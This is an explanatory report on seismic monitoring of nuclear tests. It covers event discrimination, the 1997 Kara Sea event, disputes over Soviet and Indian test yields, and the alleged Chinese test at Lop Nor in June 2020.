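Kim, Richards and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, set out how to turn P/S ratios into a decision. They took 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions recorded at one station in northeastern China and calculated the weighted sum of ratios that best separated them. If r6 is the logarithm of the P/S ratio at 6 Hz, r7 the logarithm at 7 Hz, and so on, the score is

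D = −4.33 + 14.43 r6 − 16.77 r7 − 12.04 r8 + 45.91 r9.

A positive score indicates an explosion and a negative score an earthquake. For an event with the same P/S ratio at all four frequencies, the boundary would be a ratio of about 1.4. The average scores of the two groups differed by 25.6. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, 0.57% of events would be misclassified.

That error rate comes from only 24 events and is based on the assumption that explosions and earthquakes are equally common, although earthquakes are far more common. A method that wrongly labelled 1% of the roughly 20,000 seismic events each year as explosions would raise about 200 false alarms a year.

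Trials on small events have produced mixed results:

- In Britain, Merrett, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Seismic Source Discrimination at Local and Near-Regional Distances*, studied 217 events, most of them recorded only within 400 km. P/S ratios averaged over at least six stations separated explosions from other events well above 8 Hz. A neural network trained on French data was right 95.8% of the time.
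- At the Kiruna mine in Sweden, Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination*, got at least 90% accuracy from a neural network trained locally. The P/S ratio did not reach 90%, and neither did a network trained on American data.
- In the American Pacific Northwest, a machine-learning model correctly identified 84% of explosions, according to *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025). Six analysts reviewed 17 of its apparent errors and agreed that five were earthquakes that the catalogue had wrongly listed as explosions.

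Most of the explosions in these trials were mine or quarry blasts. Miners often fire a series of charges in quick succession, which produces a different signal from a single explosion, so the error rates may not apply to nuclear tests. The Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?* reports 99% accuracy for a newer method on known American nuclear tests, up from 82%. Near the North Korean test site, Merrett and Selby (2025), in *The characterisation of announced nuclear tests and seismic events*, found that the ratio of P waves to a later, mostly shear wave clearly separated the announced tests from presumed earthquakes at two stations. Both results come from well-studied test sites, and if a state tested somewhere new, analysts would have no earlier explosions there for comparison.

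An event is harder to identify from stations that are very far away or very close. High frequencies fade over long distances, and within about 200 km the waves have not travelled far enough for local differences in the rock to average out. Livermore researchers found in *Investigating the Effectiveness of P/S Amplitude Ratios for Local Distance Event Discrimination* that results at single stations in Nevada varied widely at these short distances, and that averaging over a network helped above 6 Hz.

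### Depth, surface waves, moment tensors and aftershocks

Depth is the most decisive discriminant when seismologists can measure it. Most underground nuclear tests were less than 1.5 km down, and only one well in the world had gone much deeper than 10 km, so a seismic event 20 km down is natural. Marshall, Stewart and Lilwall had applied this argument to an earlier event in the Kara Sea in *The seismic disturbance on 1986 August 1 near Novaya Zemlya* (1989). Seismologists had not identified that event from regional station data, but P waves recorded at distant stations showed that it was an earthquake 24 km deep.

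The 1997 event was about ten times weaker, and distant stations did not detect it. Without data from distant stations or from one very close by, a shallow event and a deep one can fit the arrival times almost equally well. Analysts therefore often fix the depth at a standard value and calculate only the location. In 1997 they fixed it at zero, and The Washington Times reported this assumed depth as evidence against an earthquake.

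Schweitzer and Kennett finally estimated the depth in 2002. They reread the records from 23 stations and tested several models of how fast waves travel through the region. They concluded that the event was at least 10 km down and most likely 20 km or more. They could not determine the depth without both the P and the S arrival times from a single station, Amderma. They also looked for the repeated pulses that an underwater explosion makes as its gas bubble expands and collapses, and found none.

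Comparing P waves with surface waves fails when a small event's surface waves are too weak to stand out from the noise. Ringdal and colleagues found no surface waves from the 1997 event, so they could not make the comparison. They suggested estimating the largest surface wave that could have gone undetected, since even an upper limit might help.

A moment tensor describes the forces at the source with six numbers, which show whether the source mainly pushed outwards or sheared the rock. Seismologists adjust these numbers until the calculated waves match the recorded ones. This requires clear signals from many stations, usually of slow waves, which small events barely produce. Merrett and colleagues list moment tensors, along with depth and surface waves, as methods that often cannot be used on small events.

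Aftershocks suggest that an event was an earthquake. Ringdal and colleagues searched the Spitsbergen records by eye and found a second event, of magnitude 2.6, from the same place a little over four hours after the first. Records from Amderma later confirmed it. Richards and Kim thought this was strong evidence of an earthquake, because any aftershocks of a small nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect. Ringdal and colleagues would have preferred several aftershocks, but a search of the following two weeks turned up no more. Some larger nuclear tests have also had aftershocks, when the cavity collapsed or a nearby fault slipped, and many small earthquakes have no detected aftershocks.

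### "Not nuclear", but not an earthquake either

In October CIA director George Tenet asked four people to review all the intelligence and technical data. They were Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA; Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist on the president's intelligence advisory board; Roger Hagengruber, a vice-president of Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory; and Eugene Herrin of Southern Methodist University, who had chaired the military's main seismological advisory panel for 15 years. They gave Tenet a brief secret report at the end of the month. Smith then reported that the CIA and the White House had formally dropped their claim.

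The CIA published only a short statement, on 4 November. According to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997), the panel agreed with the CIA that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at the test site in mid-August. It found that the seismic event was almost certainly unrelated to those experiments and was not nuclear. But the panel could not determine with certainty from the seismic data whether the event was an explosion or an earthquake.

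The academics thought this far too cautious. Richards and Kim had called the evidence "straightforward" in October, and Sykes described a strong consensus for an earthquake among specialists in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada. Herrin himself had told Smith before the panel reported that the event was not ambiguous. "It's an earthquake," he said. *Testing the CTB Regime*, an Arms Control Association editorial, said the panel's refusal to identify the event as an earthquake was inexplicable and cast unwarranted doubt on whether anyone could monitor the treaty.

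The panel had better grounds for caution than the editorial allowed. In November 1997, Ringdal and colleagues also thought that the data did not permit a firm conclusion, although they considered an earthquake likely and had no evidence of an explosion. The location ruled out a test at the Russian site, but it could not by itself rule out an underwater explosion elsewhere. Some officials wondered whether water pressure had crushed the hull of an old nuclear submarine that Russia had dumped in the Kara Sea. The depth estimate that made such ideas untenable came more than four years later.

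Still, the panel and the academics both found against the CIA's original claim. They differed over how much proof an analyst needs before calling an event an earthquake. The panel also did poorly on the tests of independence, since the head of the CIA chose its members, gave them access to the evidence and kept their report secret. That dependence on the CIA makes the panel's finding against the agency's claim more credible. Its reluctance to call the event an earthquake is harder to judge, because outsiders could not read its reasoning.

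### Why Washington took so long

Eighty days passed between the event and the CIA's statement. Slow data collection explains only a small part of that delay. Ringdal and colleagues took some time to collect records from stations outside the treaty network, because nobody had set up a way to retrieve them quickly, but they were certain of the location within days. The CIA's own committee concluded in early September that the event had happened at sea and was unrelated to the activity at the test site.

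That conclusion did not reach everyone who had read the first alert. On 17 October Robert Bell, who handled defence programmes at the National Security Council, was still telling Smith that the event was more likely than not an explosion. By then the CIA had no evidence of an explosion, but it hesitated to call the event an earthquake because it had few records of earthquakes in the area for comparison. An official explained that the agency liked to have positive evidence for its judgements. The accusation was therefore much harder to correct than it had been to make, because the CIA wanted proof of an earthquake before withdrawing an alert that had rested on a few suspicious coincidences.

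The data centre in Arlington could not correct the record either, because the treaty leaves such judgements to governments, a rule the United States had insisted on during the negotiations. The centre's director, Robert North, was due to present an unclassified analysis at a conference in September, concluding that the event was most likely an earthquake. Defence Department officials objected, and the organisers withdrew the talk. The official who made that decision told Smith that it was a matter of timing, not censorship.

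Sykes suspected a political motive. President Clinton was about to send the treaty to the Senate, and opponents could use an unresolved event to argue that no one could verify compliance. Sykes counted five small earthquakes near Novaya Zemlya since 1986 and found that defence officials had treated four of them as suspicious or unexplained. The pattern is worrying, but it doesn't show who leaked the story or why. Smith's interviews support a simpler account, in which activity at the test site made analysts expect an explosion and officials were then embarrassed to admit the mistake. Some of the people involved may have had political motives while others were simply mistaken or embarrassed.

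### An Iranian earthquake and a North Korean puzzle

On 5 October 2024 a magnitude 4.5 earthquake struck northern Iran, when many people expected Israel to attack the country. Fernando, Maguire and colleagues (2025), in *The propagation of seismic waves, misinformation, and disinformation*, traced how a rumour spread that Iran had tested a nuclear weapon. The first claim they found on the social network X appeared within half an hour of the earthquake. Within a day, users were sharing a record from a station in Armenia as proof, but it showed a different event, close to the station, from about seven hours earlier. Some posts cited a lack of P waves as a sign of a nuclear test, although explosions produce strong P waves.

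This event was large enough for Fernando and colleagues to calculate a moment tensor, using slow surface waves from 22 stations around the world. They found that one block of rock had slid up over another along a gently sloping fault, as expected where the Arabian and Eurasian plates push together. The largest of the tensor's six numbers described shearing and was more than twice the size of any that described a push or pull.

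The other discriminants were less helpful. The typical P/S ratio was 1.17, at the high end for an earthquake, and a careless analyst could have presented it as a warning sign. Three other events in the same area also had ratios that were high or varied greatly between stations, so the local rock probably explains the high value. The depth was again a fixed value, and someone who had shared the wrong record early on correctly pointed out that it could not rule out a test.

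The official response was much faster than in 1997, and no government had to withdraw an accusation. The Arms Control Association reports that the CTBTO published its analysis on 7 October, using data from more than 25 stations, and found that the signals matched those of earlier earthquakes in the region.

Specialists still disagree about a far smaller event in North Korea. De Geer (2012), in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, argued that radioactive xenon and its decay products, detected at stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia, were consistent with a small nuclear test on 11 May 2010. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing*, searched an open Chinese station's records for the days he had proposed and found no explosion. In 2015 Zhang and Wen reported a magnitude 1.44 event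 on 12 May, nine minutes after the end of that search, and identified it as a nuclear test of about 3 tons. Kim and colleagues applied their P/S score to the event, classified it as an earthquake, and placed it 4 to 10 km from North Korea's 2009 test. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* (2025) drew on the same network of Chinese stations but placed the event within 2 km of the 2009 test and classified it as a small explosion. Much of the disagreement is about whether a boundary between earthquakes and explosions worked out at one station holds at another. Kim and colleagues had to assume that it does, because no single station whose records they could obtain had recorded the event as well as both earthquakes and nuclear tests. The 2025 paper argues for judging each station separately. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis, writing in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear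 Test Debate* (2015), thought a test was a reasonable hypothesis but not more likely than not. The signals were about a hundred times weaker than those from the Kara Sea, and the seismic evidence has not settled the question.

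## Estimating yield: Soviet compliance and India's 1998 claims

In the 1980s the US government and its critics disagreed about whether the largest Soviet nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk had broken the 150 kt limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Both sides relied on much the same seismic data, and they disagreed mainly about one number in the formula for estimating yield.

### From magnitude to yield

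The formula is

mb = a + b log Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons and the constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. Because log 1 is zero, a is the magnitude of a 1 kt explosion, and b is the rise in magnitude when the yield increases tenfold. Solving for the yield gives

Y = 10^((mb − a)/b).

*The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk, and a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for well-buried explosions below the water table in Nevada.

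For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1, close to the largest in dispute, the Semipalatinsk constants give (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.2, which corresponds to a yield of 10^2.2, or 158 kt. Measurement error could easily account for the 8 kt above the 150 kt limit. For the same magnitude, the Nevada constants give about 490 kt, more than three times the limit. A second pair of formulas, which the National Academies cite, gives 139 kt for Semipalatinsk and about 390 kt for Nevada, although the Nevada formula is meant for tests below 150 kt.

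Because a is in the exponent, small errors in it have a large effect on the estimated yield. If a is too low by e, the estimate is too high by a factor of 10^(e/b). With b = 0.75, an error of 0.1 raises the estimate by 36%, and an error of 0.4 more than triples it.

### Why Nevada was a poor guide to Kazakhstan

The United States derived its formula from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. At both sites the upper mantle, beneath the Earth's crust, is unusually hot, which weakens the P waves that travel through it to distant stations. The mantle under Semipalatinsk is cooler, so an explosion of the same size there produces a stronger signal at those stations. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1988 that measurements of heat flow, electrical conductivity and wave speeds supported this explanation.

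American officials had early evidence that the Nevada formula could overestimate yields at other sites. In 1965 the United States set off an 80 kt explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the formula gave a yield of 300 kt, according to van der Vink and Paine.

Rayleigh waves, which roll along the Earth's surface, provide a check on P-wave estimates because they largely bypass the hot layer. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, compared P waves and Rayleigh waves for 33 Soviet explosions. With the Nevada formula, P waves gave yields three to four times those from Rayleigh waves. The two sets of yields agreed best when Evernden and Marsh subtracted a "bias correction" of 0.45 from the P-wave magnitudes of the Semipalatinsk tests and 0.35 from those of the Novaya Zemlya tests.

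Rayleigh waves can also give a distorted yield, because an explosion can release stress already stored in the surrounding rock, which alters these surface waves. Evernden and Marsh therefore also used the arrival times of P waves, which tend to arrive late when they lose a lot of energy in the mantle. Arrival times at a Soviet station in Semipalatinsk again gave a correction of 0.45. Another method, based on the frequencies in the P waves, gave 0.35. The difference was large enough to matter for a test near the limit, but all the methods gave a large correction.

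### Half a correction

The Air Force's monitoring centre, AFTAC, began reporting Soviet yields well over 150 kt soon after the two governments started observing the limit in 1976. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 AFTAC's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to make sure it did not underestimate Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh put the official correction at 0.2 and write that the government never gave its reasons.

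The table shows how each correction would change the estimated yield of a magnitude 6.1 test. For simplicity, it uses b = 0.75 throughout and starts from a Nevada value of a = 4.05, which gives the same magnitude at 150 kt as the Nevada formula in Khalturin and colleagues.

| Bias correction | Value of a | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 541 kt |
| 0.20 (official value from 1977) | 4.25 | 293 kt |
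| 0.35 (Sykes and colleagues) | 4.40 | 185 kt |
| 0.40 (matches the later Semipalatinsk formula) | 4.45 | 158 kt |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh) | 4.50 | 136 kt |

The official correction made a test close to the limit look almost twice the legal size. The critics' published yields differ somewhat from those in the table because each group used its own magnitudes and line.

### The case for a violation

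From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Some who alleged cheating estimated the yields at 260 to 800 kt, according to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*.

Officials had reason for suspicion beyond the formula because the largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk rose from about 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after 1976, which corresponds to more than a tripling of yield. Soviet tests would have been far above the limit after the rise if they had been at the limit before it, but they could equally have started well below it. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a similar rise had occurred at the site in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya.

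The United States had also never calibrated the Soviet site with an explosion of known yield. Robert Barker, a Pentagon official who led the American side in the testing talks, told the Senate in 1987 that seismologists were extrapolating from tests done far away in different rock. He was right about the gap in the data, but that year the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The private stations the NRDC had set up near Semipalatinsk in 1986 could not supply the missing data, because Moscow had them switched off during tests.

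There was also a case for choosing a low correction. The Soviet Union knew the true yields of its own tests, so if Washington had subtracted 0.1 magnitude units too much, Moscow could have noticed the error and tested at about 200 kt while appearing to stay at 150 kt. A low correction was a reasonable precaution against missing such a violation, but it also made some legal tests look illegal, so it was a much less reasonable basis for alleging one.

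Barker also relied on the method's uncertainty, which officials described as a "factor of two". He told the Senate that a test estimated at 150 kt might have been as large as 300 kt. He argued that Soviet missile warheads had become smaller since 1974, so tests of 300 to 450 kt would now be militarily useful.

A factor-of-two uncertainty means that 95% of the estimates for a 150 kt explosion will fall between 75 and 300 kt. A 300 kt test therefore has about a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 kt or less, and the same chance of being estimated at 600 kt or more. No government could plan a series of illegal tests around such odds. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency went further than Barker in June 1988, when a House committee asked him to explain the finding of a likely violation. He answered that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable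 doubt. His answer supported the case for better verification but was not evidence that the Soviet Union had cheated.

### The critics and the government's own experts

In 1984, Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University published one of the main counter-analyses, *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*. They selected explosions that had released little or no stored stress, estimated their yields from surface waves, and used the results to calibrate the P-wave formula for the site. They estimated that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical in size and close to 150 kt, as would be expected if the Soviet Union was testing up to a limit.

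Sykes also found a contradiction in the government's figures. Without using seismic data, American intelligence had estimated the yields of warheads that the Soviet Union introduced in the mid-1970s at 300 to 600 kt. But a correction of 0.2 put five large tests before 1976 at 600 to 800 kt, which matched no known Soviet warhead, and left few tests between 300 and 600 kt. A correction of 0.35 put the same tests at 400 to 500 kt. Sykes concluded in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987) that people had generally overestimated Soviet yields.

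The critics did not agree on everything. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh estimated that the largest tests since 1978 averaged about 175 kt. They thought that details of the rock or small errors in the formula probably explained the excess, and that the Soviet Union would gain no technical advantage from testing at 175 kt instead of 150. This judgement was reasonable, but they had not demonstrated it. Their estimate was consistent with slight breaches of the limit, but not with tests of several hundred kilotons.

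Many of the government's own experts also doubted the charge. Panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government increased it several times. Livermore is one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and its director, Roger Batzel, told Congress in 1985 that the laboratory had found no evidence of cheating. The CIA changed its method of estimating Soviet yields in 1986. In May of that year, the seismologist Paul Richards told a House committee that the government's revised position was in line with the main conclusion of a 1977 report by Evernden. Censors removed some of Richards's words from the published testimony.

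The official accusation nevertheless survived. David Hafemeister, a physicist, was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987. In *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005), he writes that six agencies split evenly over whether the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA thought it had not, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought it had. President Reagan broke the tie in favour of the charge. Hafemeister believes that the correction in use was still much too low, and that politics shaped the process because the administration wanted to resist Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. He was on the losing side, so his view of the motives deserves some caution, but the split shows that some government agencies, as well as outsiders,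 rejected the accusation.

### What Congress's advisers found

In May 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment published *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, which reviewed the evidence and included calculations by Sykes and colleagues for the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, P waves alone gave yields from 140 to 176 kt, averaging about 153 kt. Adding surface waves where available reduced the average to about 150 kt.

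A few estimates will probably exceed the limit even if nobody cheats. If a country tests at exactly 150 kt, about half of the estimates will be above that. With a correction below 0.35, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit. The same method put roughly the same number of American tests over 150 kt. The office concluded that the whole pattern of Soviet testing was consistent with compliance.

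It also concluded that seismologists could reduce the uncertainty well below a factor of two by combining estimates from different kinds of seismic wave. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z). Three methods with a factor of 2 give a combined factor of about 1.5. Combining methods reduces random error but not any bias that the estimates from an uncalibrated site share. The office expected a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 for large Soviet tests without calibration and 1.3 with it. Administration witnesses called the report flawed but supplied no technical evidence when the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked for it. The committee's chairman rebuked them in a foreword to the published hearing.

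### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields on site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into the second hole. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes and shortens the cable, and recorders at the surface measure the shortening. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so engineers can calculate the yield from the wave's speed if they know the properties of the rock.

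The administration considered CORRTEX a more direct and accurate measurement than seismology from a distance. It gave the method an uncertainty factor of 1.3, the same as the Office of Technology Assessment expected from seismology at a calibrated site. But for a test near 150 kt, misjudging the distance between the bomb and the cable by one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kt. CORRTEX also requires the tester's cooperation, so it cannot detect secret tests. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX would delay a complete ban.

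In 1987, scientists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help diplomats break a deadlock, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. They arranged the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country would set off one nuclear explosion at its own test site and both countries would measure each explosion.

The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured it at 155 to 163 kt, above the 150 kt limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported a yield of 140 kt, as planned, based on measurements at distant Soviet seismic stations. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the CORRTEX reading was within the method's stated uncertainty even if the true yield was well below 150 kt. Critics had long asked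 the administration to allow for measurement error in Soviet tests, and it was now asking others to do so for an American test.

The second explosion, at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, tested the disputed formula. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) calculated the yield from surface and P waves with calibration curves they had derived before the experiment. They got 113 kt, very close to the on-site measurements. If the bias correction had been seriously wrong, the two results would have clearly differed.

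One explosion could not calibrate the whole test site. Frode Ringdal (1989) compared P-wave magnitudes with yields that Soviet scientists had published. He found that even within the area of the largest tests, magnitudes for a given yield differed by about 0.13 between the southwest and the northeast. By the formula above, that is enough to change a yield estimate by about 50%. A regional wave that travels through the crust gave much more consistent results. Van der Vink and Paine could compare estimates from this wave with four of the published Soviet yields, and every estimate was within a factor of 1.3 of the published figure. These yields came from the accused state, but false ones would have had to match records in Norway that Soviet officials did not control. The Soviet Union also gave Washington the yields of five earlier tests, which the US government refused to publish.

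In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped alleging "likely" violations and wrote instead that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit. Hafemeister thinks the government would not have changed its position without the on-site measurements, although the outside seismologists had already been essentially right. Their analyses refuted the claims of gross violation, but without a perfectly calibrated site they could not rule out a test slightly over the 150 kt limit.

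### India's claims of May 1998

In 1998 India claimed higher yields than seismologists estimated, the reverse of the usual dispute. On 11 May it announced three simultaneous underground tests with a total yield of about 55 kt: a thermonuclear device of 43 kt, a fission device of 12 kt and a small device of 0.2 kt. Van der Vink and colleagues used a magnitude of 5.2 to estimate a combined yield of about 12 kt, with a possible range of 5 to 25 kt.

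The constant a was again the main uncertainty, since nobody had calibrated the Indian site with an explosion of known yield. For magnitude 5.2, the Semipalatinsk formula gives 10 kt and the Nevada formula about 38 kt. Earthquake recordings indicated that the region carries seismic waves well, which makes the Nevada formula a poor choice. Even hot, absorbing rock would have explained only part of the gap with India's claimed yield, though a large part. Van der Vink and colleagues had also chosen a fairly high magnitude. An early American estimate was 5.4, which the US Geological Survey later revised to 5.2, and the prototype data centre for the CTBT calculated only 4.7.

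Indian officials argued that waves from the separate explosions had interfered with one another and reduced the signal. The two main shafts were about a kilometre apart, so waves could have cancelled in certain directions and at certain frequencies. Van der Vink and colleagues replied that the stations lay in many directions and had recorded a wide range of frequencies, so interference could not have weakened the signal everywhere.

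Comparing the 1998 explosions with India's 1974 test avoids most of the uncertainty about the rock, because they all took place in the same region. Records from a single array in Canada suggested that the 1998 explosions had about twice the yield of the 1974 test. India had announced 12 kt for that test. Even if that figure was correct, the 1998 total would be about 24 kt, less than half the official claim. Later reports put the 1974 yield at 8 kt or less, which would lower the 1998 total further.

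A combined yield of 12 kt would be no more than India claimed for the fission device alone, so the dispute raised doubts about whether the thermonuclear device had worked as announced. Distant records cannot settle that question because they give only the combined yield.

The same article's figures for Pakistan's tests later that month are less convincing. It equates a magnitude of 4.6 in Pakistan with about 10 kt, although the conversion it uses for India would give only about 2 kt, and it does not explain the difference. Both figures are far below the 40 to 45 kt that Pakistan announced.

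### When no signal arrives

India announced two more tests on 13 May, with yields of 0.2 and 0.6 kt, again fired simultaneously. This time no seismic signal appeared, even at Nilore in Pakistan, an open research station 750 km from the Indian test site.

To interpret the missing signal, van der Vink and colleagues estimated the smallest explosion that Nilore should have recorded. The 11 May signal had been 600 times stronger than the background noise overall, and 250 times stronger at the high frequencies where small tests show up best. These ratios correspond to 2.8 and 2.4 magnitude units, so a signal only as strong as the noise would have had a magnitude of about 2.4 to 2.8. The team set the detection threshold at magnitude 2.5, which they equated with a yield of about 10 tons for an explosion in firm contact with hard rock.

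Indian press releases later described the site as a sand dune, and loose sand transmits much less energy to the ground than rock does. Van der Vink and colleagues therefore raised their upper limit to 100 tons, an eighth of the 800 tons that India claimed. Data from Khalturin and colleagues suggest that poor contact with the ground could not have made an 800-ton explosion undetectable. They list chemical explosions of 500 to 5,000 tons on the surface in Kazakhstan, whose magnitudes were about 1.0 to 1.2 units lower than their formula gives for the most efficient explosions in hard rock. By the same formula, an 800-ton explosion that lost 1.2 units would still have had a magnitude of about 3.4. If the rock between the test site and Nilore carried waves as well as the earthquake records suggest, the station should have detected it.

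The missing signal therefore contradicts India's announced yields, but it does not show that India tested nothing. The devices may have produced only a few tons each, or failed almost completely. A large cavity could also have muffled a bigger explosion, but van der Vink and colleagues saw no sign of such a cavity, and India had little reason to hide tests it was announcing.

An upper limit like this also depends on a working instrument. Nilore was recording on 13 May, but its data stopped two hours before Pakistan's first test on 28 May. Other stations still recorded that explosion because it was large. If Pakistan had also tried to set off a device of a few tens of tons that day, seismologists could not have used Nilore's data to tell whether it exploded.

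## At the limit of detection: the alleged Chinese test of June 2020

At 09:18 UTC on 22 June 2020, a seismic station at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan recorded a very weak signal from the direction of Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site. The signal attracted no public attention until February 2026, when the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test that day and muffling it in an underground cavity. American officials put the event's magnitude at 2.75, which means it shook the ground less than a fifth as much as the Kara Sea earthquake. Seismologists outside the US government have examined the signal but can neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

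### From suspicion to accusation

American suspicions predated the event. As Liang recounts, the State Department wrote in its annual compliance report of August 2019 that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but did not allege a violation. The next report, of June 2020, listed heavy digging at Lop Nor, possible preparations to run the site all year, and steel chambers for containing explosions. It added that China had frequently blocked data from its IMS stations. Ford (2026), who helped prepare the report as a senior State Department official, points out in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* that officials had drafted this text before 22 June and put further information in a secret annex.

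In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, alleged at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them (DiNanno, 2026, *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*). He gave no time, place or magnitude for the June 2020 test. He mentioned yields "in the hundreds of tons" only for tests he said China was preparing.

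Robert Floyd replied for the CTBTO the same day. He said the monitoring network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

At the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, supplied the missing details on 17 February: the time, the magnitude and the Kazakh station. He said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026). Floyd then issued another statement, confirming "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", at 09:18 (CTBTO, 2026). They were far below 500 tonnes, and nobody could confidently determine their cause from this data alone.

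*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi 2026) finds it unclear why the CTBTO first reported nothing and then, eleven days later, reported two events with coordinates. The most likely reason is that DiNanno had given only a date, whereas Yeaw gave the minute, and an analyst who knows the minute can look for signals too weak to have entered any bulletin. Even so, Floyd's wording of 6 February was too strong, because if nobody can determine what caused an event, nobody can rule out that it was consistent with a small test. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited that wording as further confirmation that nothing had happened.

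In Geneva on 23 February, Yeaw was a little more cautious, calling the event "a probable explosion based upon comparisons between historic explosions and earthquakes". He added that it looked like a single blast and not like a typical mining explosion. China's ambassador, Shen Jian, called the accusation "completely unfounded" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing (Tribune Chronicle, *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). China did not comment on the seismic events themselves (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026).

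### Two locations from one station

The CTBTO placed the two events near 40.65°N, 89.22°E and 41.08°N, 89.63°E. These points are about 59 km apart.

Neither of the CTBTO's points is at the test site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) placed a later earthquake at 41.88°N, 88.10°E, about 25 km northwest of the site's tunnels. The tunnels must therefore be near 41.7°N, 88.3°E, 130 to 140 km from both points. If the CTBTO's coordinates were exact, they would refute the claim that this signal came from Lop Nor, much as the offshore location refuted the 1997 claim.

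But the coordinates are far from exact. NORSAR found the signal only at Makanchi, according to Osugi, and the CTBTO published no error estimates with its coordinates. Makanchi is an array, so an analyst can get a rough location from it alone. The lag between P and S waves gives the distance, and the order in which the wave reaches the sensors gives the direction.

The CTBTO's two points are 881 and 865 km from Makanchi, in directions that differ by slightly less than 4 degrees. At that range, a 4-degree error moves a location sideways by about 60 km. Almost all the separation between the points therefore comes from a small difference in direction, which is easy to get wrong when the signal is weak, so both signals could have come from the same place.

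The gap between these points and the test site is harder to explain. From the Makanchi station, the site is within about 3 degrees of the direction to these points, but it is only about 740 km away. By the rule from the Kara Sea case, 10.6 km for each second of lag, the analysts would have had to misjudge the lag by 12 or 13 seconds. That would be a gross error on a clear record, but on a noisy one an analyst might mistake a later wave for the first S wave. The CTBTO gave no arrival times, so its statement does not show whether the events were really that far from the site.

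The 12-second interval has no agreed explanation either. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that a pair of jolts can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from two earthquakes. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, favours the collapse explanation and thinks it strengthens the case against China. That explanation works only if the CTBTO's coordinates are wrong, because a cavity cannot collapse 59 km from where it was created.

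### What the waves look like

Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that the ratios of the different waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he thought a natural event was still possible. "I would not say that there's really strong conclusive evidence," he said. In a press release two days later, which Liang quotes, NORSAR said that the P waves were strong compared with the S waves, but natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them.

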